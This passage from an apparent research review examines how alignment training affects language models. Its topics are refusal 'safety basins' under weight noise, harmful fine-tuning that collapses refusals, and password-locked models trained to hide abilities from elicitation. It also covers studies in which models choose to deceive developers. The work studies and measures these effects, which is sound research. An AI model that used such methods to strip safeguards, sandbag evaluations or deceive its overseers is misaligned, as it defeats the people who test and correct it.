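Here $\theta_i$ is the weights of layer $i$, and $d_i$ is the part of the random direction in that layer. The noise in each layer is scaled to the norm of that layer's weights, so an α of 0.1 adds noise with one tenth of that norm. Without this scaling, comparisons between networks could be misleading, because doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of another can leave a network's output unchanged but alter how much noise of a fixed size affects it.

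The tests used chat versions of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. At each step along the line, the model answered 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, always choosing the most likely next token. A program then searched the answers for refusal phrases. The attack success rate, $S$, is the percentage of answers that contain no refusal phrase.

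In all four models, $S$ stayed close to its starting level while α was small, then rose very steeply. Peng and colleagues named the flat region the safety basin. In sample answers from Llama 2 at an α of −0.25, the model solved a simple sum correctly but complied with a harmful request. At +0.25, it still refused the request but got the sum wrong. At ±0.5, it produced gibberish. The answers at −0.25 show that noise can remove the default while the model still works.

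The program counts gibberish as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrases. This inflates $S$ at the far ends of the line, where the text became much less fluent once α went beyond about 0.4. But a basin also appeared when a separate classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, so the phrase search did not create it.

To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over all perturbations up to half the length of the weights:

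$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big] \quad \text{over the } \alpha \text{ with } S(\alpha) < 100$$

Peng and colleagues averaged VISAGE over three random directions. The score excludes every perturbed model that never refuses, so it measures how deep the basin is rather than how wide. A model that refused everything up to an α of 0.1 and nothing beyond would score 100, and so would one whose cutoff was 0.4. If the excluded models were counted, the scores would be 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest adding a measure of width.

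Even so, the score separates models whose defaults look the same. Without noise, each of the four models refused at least 97.5 per cent of a larger set of 520 requests. Their VISAGE scores ranged from 90.4 for Llama 3 to 77.4 for Vicuna (73.3 in another table in the same paper). How often a model shows its default is therefore a poor guide to how well that default withstands noise.

### The line from the base model to the chat model

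Peng and colleagues also followed a straight line between two real models, the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + t\,\theta_{\text{chat}}$$

At $t = 0$ the weights are those of the base model, and at $t = 1$ those of the chat model. The attack success rate was far lower at the chat end, as expected. With the chat template in place, it also stayed low as the weights moved some distance back towards the base model. This surprised the researchers, because a little fine-tuning can break a chat model's refusals, and they had thought that small changes to the weights might raise the rate sharply.

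The prompt format affected the results at the base model's end of the line. When it received the chat template, the base model answered some requests by repeating the template's standing instructions, which contain words that the program mistakenly counted as a refusal.

Of these experiments, this line comes closest to comparing a model before and after its training as an assistant. Along it, partly undoing that training leaves the default in place. But the training included both SFT and RLHF, so the flat region can't be attributed to preference training alone.

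### Basins for maths, code and general knowledge

Behaviours other than refusal also have basins. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added noise to the weights of newer chat models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured refusal on AdvBench, general knowledge, school maths and programming. The noise had the same standard deviation σ for every weight in every layer. In each case, they describe a region where the score hardly changes, surrounded by one where it collapses.

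For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at exactly 1 up to a σ of 0.001, and the maths and general knowledge scores did not change up to 0.0015. The programming score began to slip earlier.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B had hardly any flat region, and the 32B version's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's. Peng and colleagues had also found a wider safety basin in Llama 2 13B than in Llama 2 7B.

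In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as wide as the basin for general knowledge. Refusals in these models may therefore last until the noise breaks the whole network, in which case the edge of the safety basin would not show where the default changes to an alternative. Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than its basin for general knowledge, so its default failed before its general knowledge did.

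Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a broad basin for basic abilities and that later stages create narrower ones near it for safety, maths and code. They tested only finished chat models, because base models could not take the tests in conversation. They therefore inferred what each stage does from how the basins of finished models overlap, without observing the basins form.

### How many directions are safe?

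A few random directions may be unrepresentative, but they can still give a statistical lower bound on the share of all directions in which the score survives. Suppose a tester tries $n$ random directions and the score survives in all of them. If it survived in only 90 per cent of all directions, this result would have probability $0.9^n$, which drops below 0.5 per cent at 51 directions. After 51 successes, the tester can therefore state with 99 per cent confidence that the score survives in more than 90 per cent of directions (the method allows for an error of 0.5 per cent on each side).

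Using a calculation of this type, Chen and colleagues claim 99 per cent confidence that over 90 per cent of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged when the noise has a σ of 0.01. This fits poorly with the paper's other results. The raw refusal score stayed constant only up to 0.001, the paper elsewhere gives the basin's size as 0.003, and programming ability was gone by 0.006. It is plausible that most directions are safe at some level of noise, but 0.01 is doubtful.

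### Does ability fade or collapse?

The two papers disagree about ability. Peng and colleagues report that ability is highest at or near the original weights and fades gradually as noise increases, and conclude that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues report that ability, like safety, stays flat and then collapses. They attribute the difference to scoring. They counted whole answers as right or wrong, but believe the earlier paper used likelihoods, the probabilities a model gives to particular texts.

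Scoring answers as right or wrong can produce a flat region even when the model is changing steadily. Suppose a model's first word decides whether it refuses, and growing noise in the weights lowers the log-odds of refusing from 5 to 3, then to 1, then to −1. The probability of a refusal falls from 99 per cent to 95, 73 and 27. If the most likely word is always chosen, the model refuses at the first three noise levels and complies at the fourth, so the score stays flat and then drops. Sampling at temperature 1 would already give a compliant answer about a quarter of the time at the third level.

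Chen and colleagues confirm this effect in their own data, where Qwen2.5-7B's curve was smooth when they scored it by likelihood. They argue that thresholds don't explain everything, because within the basin the model often phrased its answer differently and still got it right. A sharp edge also suggests that most requests reach their thresholds at about the same level of noise. If those levels varied widely, the score over 80 requests would decline gradually.

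But the scoring may not fully account for the disagreement. Peng and colleagues measured ability with multiple-choice questions, which also have a threshold if each answer counts as right or wrong. They tested only one older model, on three subjects (algebra, American history and foreign policy) and along a single random direction, and the curves differed a lot between subjects. On foreign policy, the model did slightly better at an α of 0.15 than with no noise.

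The two kinds of noise also differ. Dividing σ by the typical size of a weight in the layer converts it to α. If that size were 0.02, a σ of 0.003 would equal an α of 0.15. The same σ would be a larger relative disturbance in a layer with smaller weights, so unscaled noise may break a few sensitive layers while leaving the rest almost unharmed. The two sets of curves need not match, because they come from different models, tests and noise. The programming scores in the table also show some of both patterns, falling by 14 percentage points before the collapse.

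As with steering, a wider basin may only mean that the default has become more frequent. If preference training raised the starting log-odds of refusal from 5 to 10, the flat region in the example would double in width, even though each unit of noise would still have the same effect.

### A wide basin with a cliff nearby

Chen and colleagues call the results for random noise the most-case landscape, since nearly all random directions give similar results. For the worst-case landscape, they used gradients to find the direction in which a step of a given length does the most damage. Every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted in that direction.

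The two results are compatible because the weights can move in so many directions. Random noise with a standard deviation of σ in each of $n$ weights has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 251 for 7 billion weights and a σ of 0.003. But the noise is spread equally over all directions, so it moves the model only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen beforehand, far too little to reach a cliff 0.1 away in that direction. Even if a million independent directions led to cliffs, the noise would move the model only about 3 along all of them combined.

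Training does not spread its changes to the weights this way. The table compares the noise with the distances Chen and colleagues measured between the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and other models.

| Change to the chat model | Length |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a σ of 0.003 | 251 |
| To an official version with further fine-tuning | 152 |
| Back to the base model | 26 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 3.1 |
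| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.07 |

The base model is only about a tenth as far from the post-trained model as the edge of the basin is in a random direction. Post-training therefore added everything it did, including the default, by moving the weights much less than the random movements that the default survives. Random noise hardly ever undoes this change, because that would take a movement of 26 units in one particular direction, and the noise moves the weights only about 0.003 units in that direction.

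Chen and colleagues state that common fine-tuning runs all stay within the basin, and take this as support for the idea that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves earlier abilities. Their measurements include an exception, a DeepSeek version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that lies 359 away from the original. The comparison is also misleading because it measures distance and ignores direction. Judged by distance alone, the run on harmful examples is the safest in the table. Yet when they moved the weights further in that run's direction, refusals collapsed quickly while the scores for knowledge, maths and code stayed intact. The direction of the further fine-tuned official version was about as harmless as a random one, and Alpaca's direction fell in between.

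The paper's small-scale experiment shows this even more clearly. In a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters, random noise with a σ of 0.01 raised the loss (the average negative log-probability of the right next token) from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web text, raised it to 4.90 while moving the weights only a hundredth as far. This also contradicts the paper's suggestion that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from well-meant fine-tuning, unless the noise is allowed to move the weights much further.

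Mathematics does provide one link between the random basin and the nearest cliff. Let $s$ be a score between 0 and 1, averaged over random noise ε with standard deviation σ, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. For any move from weights θ to θ′,

$$s(\theta') \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(s(\theta)) - \frac{\lVert\theta' - \theta\rVert}{\sigma}\right), \qquad s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[S(\theta + \varepsilon)]$$

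In this formula, $S$ is the share of safe answers. The bound holds in every direction, including the worst, but only for a model that has noise added to its weights when it runs. If σ is 0.003 and $S$ starts at 0.9, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.5 after the weights move by 0.004 and to 0.02 after they move by 0.01. The run on harmful examples moved the weights by 0.07, which is too far for the guarantee to be useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the guaranteed region.

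### Width along the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, measured how strongly the width of the safe region depends on direction. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to find the direction in which alignment had moved the model. They then compared how far the weights could move along this line while the model stayed safe with how far they could move along a direction found by fine-tuning on harmful data.

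| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 13 |
| Qwen 2 | 0.659 | 0.015 | 44 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.307 | 0.005 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues describe the region as a narrow safety basin and warn that moving the weights perpendicular to the alignment direction quickly destroys safety. The table supports this for the harmful direction they tested, but it can't be true of most perpendicular directions. Almost any random direction in a space with billions of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the alignment direction, and the other two papers found that models survive random changes well.

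The figures also don't show which way along the alignment line a model can safely move, because the measure records the longest safe movement in either direction. How robust the default is depends on how far the model can safely move back towards the unaligned model, whereas a long movement away from the unaligned model may just make refusals more likely.

### Comparing basins before and after training

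None of these experiments measured a basin immediately before and after preference training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, show that such a comparison is practical, although they applied it to a later stage. They computed VISAGE from 100 random directions before and after fine-tuning two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples from the Dolly instruction dataset. With randomly chosen examples, the score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

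The models' default behaviour changed less than their VISAGE scores. Without noise, Qwen's attack success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, while its VISAGE score fell by 21.5 points. Llama's attack success rate rose by 6.6 points, while its VISAGE score fell by 14.9. The training therefore seems to have made refusals less resistant to noise as well as less frequent. These VISAGE scores are not comparable with those of Peng and colleagues, because the later paper set the range of noise separately for each model.

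A different measure gives a different impression of very similar training. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025), mapped how the likelihood of harmful text changed as a Llama 3 chat model's weights were moved along directions chosen with gradients. The researchers did this before and after fine-tuning the model on Dolly. The curvature of the two maps differed by only 1.46 per cent for harmful text, compared with 20.37 per cent for general text. The researchers infer that fine-tuning leaves the structure behind safe behaviour largely intact.

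The measure doesn't fully support that inference. A map of likelihoods can keep the same curvature while all the likelihoods rise or fall, and a small shift may be enough to turn a refusal into compliance. The map and the refusal score can therefore both be accurate, but only the refusal score shows whether the default has changed.

Training can also change the width of a basin while barely changing the starting performance, as the theory of preference training allows. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of their GPT-2 model with random noise added to the weights at every step. Before the trained weights were disturbed, its loss was 3.11, compared with 3.05 for the first copy. When they were disturbed with noise at a σ of 0.035, the first copy's loss rose to 7.41 and the second's only to 3.52. A wide basin in a finished chatbot may therefore be due to its size or pretraining rather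 than to training on human preferences.

Refusal is also an unusual default because developers train for it deliberately and a program can score it easily. A habit of hedging on moral questions or of choosing the number 7 may have a much smaller margin over its alternatives, and these papers did not test how noise affects such habits.

### Does an alternative have a basin too?

The little evidence about alternatives comes from changing the prompt and the weights together. Peng and colleagues tested jailbreak prompts on copies of the models they were written for, with noise added to the weights, and small amounts of noise often made the prompts fail. In these cases compliance, the alternative behaviour, withstood less noise than refusal normally does. But only four of the prompts for Llama 2 worked on the original model. Automated searches had also fitted the jailbreaks to those exact weights,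 so an alternative that a user gets by asking plainly might withstand much more noise.

The prompt can also change the default's basin. Removing the system prompt from an early version of Mistral lowered its VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8, but lowered Llama 2's by less than 5 points. Much of that Mistral version's basin evidently depended on the system prompt rather than the weights alone.

A direct test would add the same noise, scaled by layer, to the checkpoints from before and after preference training. The tester would ask each noisy model a set of questions, first with no viewpoint given and then with an instruction to argue the less favoured side. They would sample answers at temperature 1 as well as taking the most likely ones, and discard gibberish. If preference training has made the alternative more fragile, the instruction will start to fail at a lower noise level after training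 than before, even if both checkpoints follow it perfectly without noise.

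## Are abilities removed by the training, or only harder to reach?

A chatbot that never writes a cruel joke, even when a user asks for one, may have lost the ability or may still have it. Observing what the chatbot writes can't show which is true, because it would write no cruel jokes in either case. Researchers' positions on what alignment training does can be grouped into three claims, which differ on what should bring the behaviour back.

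| Claim | What the training does | What should restore the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Changes which existing behaviours the model uses | A suitable prompt |
| Blocking | Leaves the ability intact but adds a thin change that keeps it out of the answers | A small change inside the network, or brief retraining |
| Erasure | Alters the ability until it no longer works | Learning it again, as slowly as a model that never had it |

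Different claims may hold for different abilities of the same model.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of the selection claim is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 examples, mostly from community forums such as Stack Exchange, without any preference training.

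Crowd workers then compared the new model's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal or better 43 per cent of the time against GPT-4 and 65 per cent of the time against text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. It also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

The result shows that it was easy to get that base model to respond in the manner of an assistant. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether its other behaviours had become harder to obtain, so the result provides little evidence about what happens to everything else the base model could do.

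Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in the token probabilities. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its top token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 per cent. The tokens it ranked below third were mostly stylistic or cautionary, such as "However", "Remember" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, both models had the same top choices for "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight.

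These counts make the change look smaller than it is. Ranks don't measure confidence, so a token whose probability rises from 50 to 99 per cent counts as unchanged. If that happens at 20 positions in a row, the chance of getting the same 20 tokens rises from about one in a million to 82 per cent. The base model was also predicting each token from the chat model's preceding words rather than its own. Once a reply has opened with an apology, a base model will probably continue it as a refusal, so a complete change of answer may show up as only a few changed tokens.

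The comparison also shows only that the base model can easily continue in the chat model's style, not that the chat model can still produce what the base model would have written. To test that, researchers would need to give the base model's answers to the chat model and check how far their tokens had dropped in its ranking.

The same limitation applies to the prompting experiment by Lin and colleagues. With a system prompt and as few as three worked examples, base models matched or beat some post-trained versions on a test of 1,000 instructions. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that such studies show only that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, not how much of ordinary alignment's effect is superficial.

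### Measuring access in bits

Part of the dispute comes from the hypothesis being vague. Some critics, including Lambert, take it to imply that a model's score on a task should level off after a little training, and point to tasks where it keeps rising. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that both sides could test:

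$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of δ on task $T$ when it can use a model with weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of changes to the weights. The definition has the same form as $C_\tau(a)$, which measures how hard an alternative is to reach, but it measures both prompts and further training in bits.

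For some tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong results from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Pretraining made high scores possible, but reaching them could take programs megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

The tasks were maths, translation and following instructions, all of which developers want a model to do well. The experiment therefore shows that post-training makes favoured behaviours easier to obtain. Measuring a disfavoured style or opinion in the same way, before and after preference training, would show whether it had become harder to obtain.

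No procedure can compute the true minimum, so a tester can only search for short programs and report the shortest one found. Finding a short program that works shows that the ability is accessible, but failing to find one doesn't show that the ability is gone. The definition also leaves out the effort of searching. Suppose a model shows an ability only when the prompt contains a certain password of ten lower-case letters. The password takes up about six bytes, so the ability counts as very accessible, but a tester who doesn't know the password might have to try up to about 141 trillion possibilities.

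### Small models whose abilities are known

It is hard to say what a chatbot has lost without knowing what its base model could do. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by using small models built to have chosen abilities. Some learned to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, while others had a counting program compiled directly into their weights.

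Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b. In some versions of the training data, the number of b's in every string was exactly one more than the number of a's. A model could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's, which it could already do, and adding one. They call an extra step like this, built on top of an existing ability, a wrapper. Judged by its outputs, a model with this wrapper seems to have lost the ability to count a's.

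In the models that had seen few examples of counting b's in pretraining, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's. A linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the activations, could also recover the number of a's, so the network was still computing it. Removing a few neurons is unlikely to create a counting procedure, so this is strong evidence that the fine-tuning had blocked the ability. But the results depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They were clearest at a hundredth of the pretraining rate. At a tenth, the probe became less accurate in some models, which suggests that the fine-tuning had damaged the ability itself.

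The researchers also retrained the models to count a's. A quick recovery might mean that the ability had survived, or only that counting a's is easy to learn. They therefore needed a control, a model that had never learned to count a's. If $n$ is the number of training steps a model needs to reach a given score, we can express the advantage over the control as a saving:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{n_{\text{control}}}$$

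A saving near 100 per cent suggests that the ability survived, whereas erasure would give a saving near 0. The control took about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy. Models that had often practised counting b's in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, a saving of 78 to 98 per cent. Those that had rarely practised it needed about 3,000 steps, a saving of about a third. The control could already count b's, which probably helped it, so the savings would be larger if measured against a model that had never counted anything.

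The small saving occurred in the same setting where removing a few neurons restored the ability, so retraining can be slow even when the ability is intact, perhaps because small training steps take a long time to undo the wrapper. Relearning time can make an ability seem either more or less intact than it is.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with models that write short stories. They trained the models to include plot twists on request, then fine-tuned them to stop. When they only filtered twists out of the training data, 44 to 69 per cent of stories still had one. Combining filtering with randomisation reduced the share to 12 per cent, the same as in a control model whose pretraining had contained no twists. The table shows how the share changed as the researchers trained these models to write twists again.

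| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists suppressed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists suppressed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The suppressed models recovered faster, but the control also learned quickly. Without the control, a rise from 12 to 44 per cent in 300 steps might have been mistaken for the revival of a hidden ability. The samples also seem small. Nearly all the percentages in the full results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only 16 stories. If so, the gap between 56 and 31 per cent after 30 steps is nine stories against five. The suppressed models' training loss is better evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps it fell to a level that the controls never reached.

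### A bypass in a model trained with DPO

Those experiments trained models on examples, without preferences. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines preference training, using DPO to make a small GPT-2 model less toxic. The researchers first found vectors in the network's layers that made offensive words more likely when certain activations triggered them. DPO hardly changed these vectors. Small changes across the network shifted the activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. Making the vectors easier to trigger restored the toxic behaviour.

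The DPO loss helps explain why the vectors survived. If $x$ is the log-odds that the loss assigns to the preferred response, the strength of the training signal is

$$\left|\frac{d}{dx}\left[-\log \sigma(x)\right]\right| = \sigma(-x)$$

The signal is 0.5 at the start, when $x$ is 0, and falls to 0.007 when $x$ reaches 5. Once a bypass has made the preferred response likely enough, little signal remains to remove the ability it bypasses.

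This is the most direct evidence that preference training blocks a behaviour, but it covers one small model and one kind of behaviour. Toxicity depends heavily on particular words, which may be easy to store in a few vectors. An ability such as inferring someone's opinions from a list of past answers probably depends on many parts of the network working together, and small changes spread across the network could damage it more.

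### Elasticity

If the old behaviours remain in the model, further training might bring them back even when nobody intends it to. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They define an aligned model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than the alignment did, can bring its behaviour close to what it was before.

Their theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token that the model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress all its training data perfectly, and they argue that it favours the largest dataset. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, compression of the pretraining data and of the alignment data should change roughly in the ratio

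$$\frac{\text{change for alignment data}}{\text{change for pretraining data}} \approx \frac{\text{size of pretraining data}}{\text{size of alignment data}}$$

If there is a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the disturbance should affect the alignment data about a thousand times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the pretraining data to a stiff spring and the alignment data to a weak one, joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring further.

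The theory's weak point is that it treats the model as trained on all the data together, so the order doesn't matter. Developers train on alignment data last, and recent training can have a disproportionately large effect. The LIMA examples came to about 750,000 tokens, which is tiny compared with any pretraining corpus, yet they changed how a large model answered most requests. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers list as its main limitation.

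Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model backwards, towards an earlier version, than forwards, towards a later one. They saved three successive versions of a model during SFT and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers (backwards) and earlier versions on later versions' answers (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and about 0.1. But the two directions used different texts, and earlier versions may write more predictable answers, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them. The earliest version had also been through some SFT, so training towards it is not the same as returning to the base model.

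In the second experiment, the researchers tested for a rebound by training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. The scores fell quickly at first, then levelled off. Models trained on more positive reviews or safe answers started with higher scores but ended with lower ones. Larger models and longer pretraining made the first drop steeper.

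We'd expect a quick fall that levels off when training moves a model towards any new target, so this pattern is weak evidence of a return to pretraining. The reversed order is more interesting, because models moving steadily towards the same target should stay in the same order. The reversal could be a rebound, or it could happen because a model with more practice on a type of prompt learns the opposite response to that prompt more readily. Training towards a target that differed from both the positive examples and the base model's behaviour would help to separate these explanations.

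### A test that found no return

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, looked for elasticity under ordinary further training and did not find it. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They then tested the models on scenarios in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. Before post-training, the model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs raised it to 51 per cent, while adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9 per cent.

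All four models then went through the same SFT, on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model now chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with well-behaved examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Finally, the researchers trained the models on another 1.86 million conversations of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' rates generally stayed where they were at the end of post-training and did not drift back towards those after pretraining.

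What the models were further trained on probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Ji and colleagues trained their models on the opposite of the behaviour they had just taught, while Tice and colleagues used unrelated material. The models in Tice and colleagues' study had also gone through hundreds of times as much alignment training. Their result doesn't refute elasticity, which by definition requires only that some simple procedure can bring the old behaviour back. But it is evidence against the compression theory's stronger prediction that any small disturbance should mostly damage the alignment.

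The newer test also has weaknesses. The model with well-behaved examples had almost the same rate before and after post-training, so only the models that had changed more could show a rebound to their earlier rates. The further training also included multiple-choice questions, the same format as the test, which may have helped keep the answers stable.

Two other findings from Tice and colleagues fit poorly with a pull towards pretraining. The model pretrained with extra documents about misbehaving AIs ended post-training less misaligned than the unfiltered model, although such a pull should have made it more misaligned. And when they fine-tuned all four models on narrowly harmful advice, every one became broadly misaligned, including the one that had started at 9 per cent. Harmful examples can therefore change a model quickly without returning it to how it usually behaved before post-training.

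The work also shows that proper controls are affordable at this scale, since the researchers estimate a cost of about $35,000 per model. A team could pretrain one model on text that includes a certain style and another on text without it, use DPO to train both away from that style, and compare how quickly each learns to write in it.

### When elicitation fails

Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show an ability it may have. If every method fails, the ability may be absent, or the methods may be too weak. We can find out how strong the methods are by trying them on models deliberately built with a hidden ability.

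In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues built such test models, which they called password-locked. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden performance fully without the password. Reinforcement learning, which scored the model's attempts without showing it good answers, also often worked, but less reliably.

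Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those behind a different password. This helps make up for the lack of a control, because if demonstrations in one subject restore performance in an unrelated one, the model must already have had the second ability. The recognition training by Dierking and colleagues is weaker evidence of the same kind, because they tested its effects only on the same sort of cultural question.

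In 2025, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden abilities harder to recover by training the models to disrupt their own internal processing when the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting still recovered the hidden ability, but activation steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked. A tester who used only prompts and steering would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't program.

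Results like these tell us how much weight to give a failure. Let $r$ be the share of hidden abilities that a method recovers, and suppose that it never produces an ability that was absent. After a failure,

$$\frac{P(\text{absent})}{P(\text{hidden})} \;\text{ rises by a factor of }\; \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If an ability is equally likely to be absent or hidden before testing, and a method that recovers 90 per cent of hidden abilities fails to recover it, the probability that it is absent rises to 91 per cent. If the method recovers only 20 per cent of hidden abilities, the probability rises to only 56 per cent.

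The recovery rates from these test models may overstate how well abilities can be recovered after preference training. A password-locked model has to keep its hidden ability because its training also rewards it for performing well with the password. Preference training may not reward an unpopular style under any prompt, so it may not preserve the model's ability to write in that style.

### Candidates for real loss

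Neural networks can lose abilities. Training on a new task often destroys performance on an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, though large pretrained language models are unusually resistant to it. OpenAI found a milder form when it trained InstructGPT. Training only on customers' tasks made the model worse at some academic language tests, which OpenAI called an alignment tax. However, a lower score is not evidence that an ability was erased unless someone also measures how quickly the model can regain that ability.

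Several losses that looked serious turned out to be reversible. For example, a few updates restored the recognition lost after one-sided training. Spectrum Tuning also largely restored instruction-tuned models' ability to learn from examples, but there was no control, so its 39,000 sequences may have taught part of the ability again.

The failures that are hardest to reverse come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. ProRL usually couldn't solve the problems it had stopped solving after this training, even when given the start of a correct solution. This is stronger evidence that abilities were removed than anything found after preference training. But supplying part of a solution is still prompting, and the programming test by Hofstätter and colleagues shows that prompting can fail even when a model has the ability. Brief fine-tuning on other problems, alongside a control, would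 be a stronger test.

The KL penalty in preference training also gives only limited protection against gradual loss of abilities, because it covers only responses to the training prompts. An ability that those prompts never call for can deteriorate without changing the penalty. OpenAI reduced its alignment tax by mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, so that the model continued to train on predicting ordinary text.

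## Can training keep the preferred default without closing off the alternatives?

Ordinary preference training scores each response on its own. A joke earns the same reward whether the model tells it once or to everyone who asks, so the reward does not discourage repetition. Researchers have tried several changes to the training to correct this. If a change restores variety without lowering quality, it also shows that the model did not have to lose variety to gain quality.

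### Choosing rare winners

DPO learns from pairs of responses, and developers often build each pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in a pool. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss but chooses the pairs differently. It forms one group of responses with scores near the top of the range and another with scores near the bottom. The winner is the rarest response in the top group, and the loser is the most common one in the bottom group. A setting called ρ determines how much of the score range each group covers. At 0 per cent the method is the same as ordinary DPO, and at 50 per cent the two groups together cover the whole range. "Rare" can mean that the model gives the response a low probability, that its words seldom appear in the other responses, or that another language model rates it as unusual.

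In the first test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. Before the new training, it named more than 10 per cent of these people Astrid. The researchers drew 10,000 replies and divided the number of different names, cities or jobs by the number of valid replies. Averaged across the three, the result was 24 per cent for the starting model, 9 per cent after DPO with fresh samples throughout training, and 54 per cent after DivPO with the same sampling. Over 99 per cent of replies were valid after either method, and a separate reward model gave them almost the same average score, so the loss of variety under DPO was clearly not necessary for quality on this task.

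However, DivPO made the model's replies here more varied than they were before training. Every valid reply had the same reward, so the rejected replies included valid ones about people with common names. The training pushed the model away from common answers, which probably explains the increase in variety.

DivPO did lower the reward when some responses were better than others. In a task that asked for five keywords for a story, a ρ of 30 per cent produced 74.6 per cent more variety than DPO, with a reward 6.4 per cent lower. When the original Instruct model turned these keywords into stories, the stories contained 15 per cent more distinct words than those from DPO's keywords, and their reward was about 2 per cent lower. At a ρ of 50 per cent, the stories contained 30 per cent more distinct words and their reward was 7 per cent lower. Lanchantin and colleagues measured variety by wording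 and quality by a reward model, so we don't know whether readers would find the plots more original.

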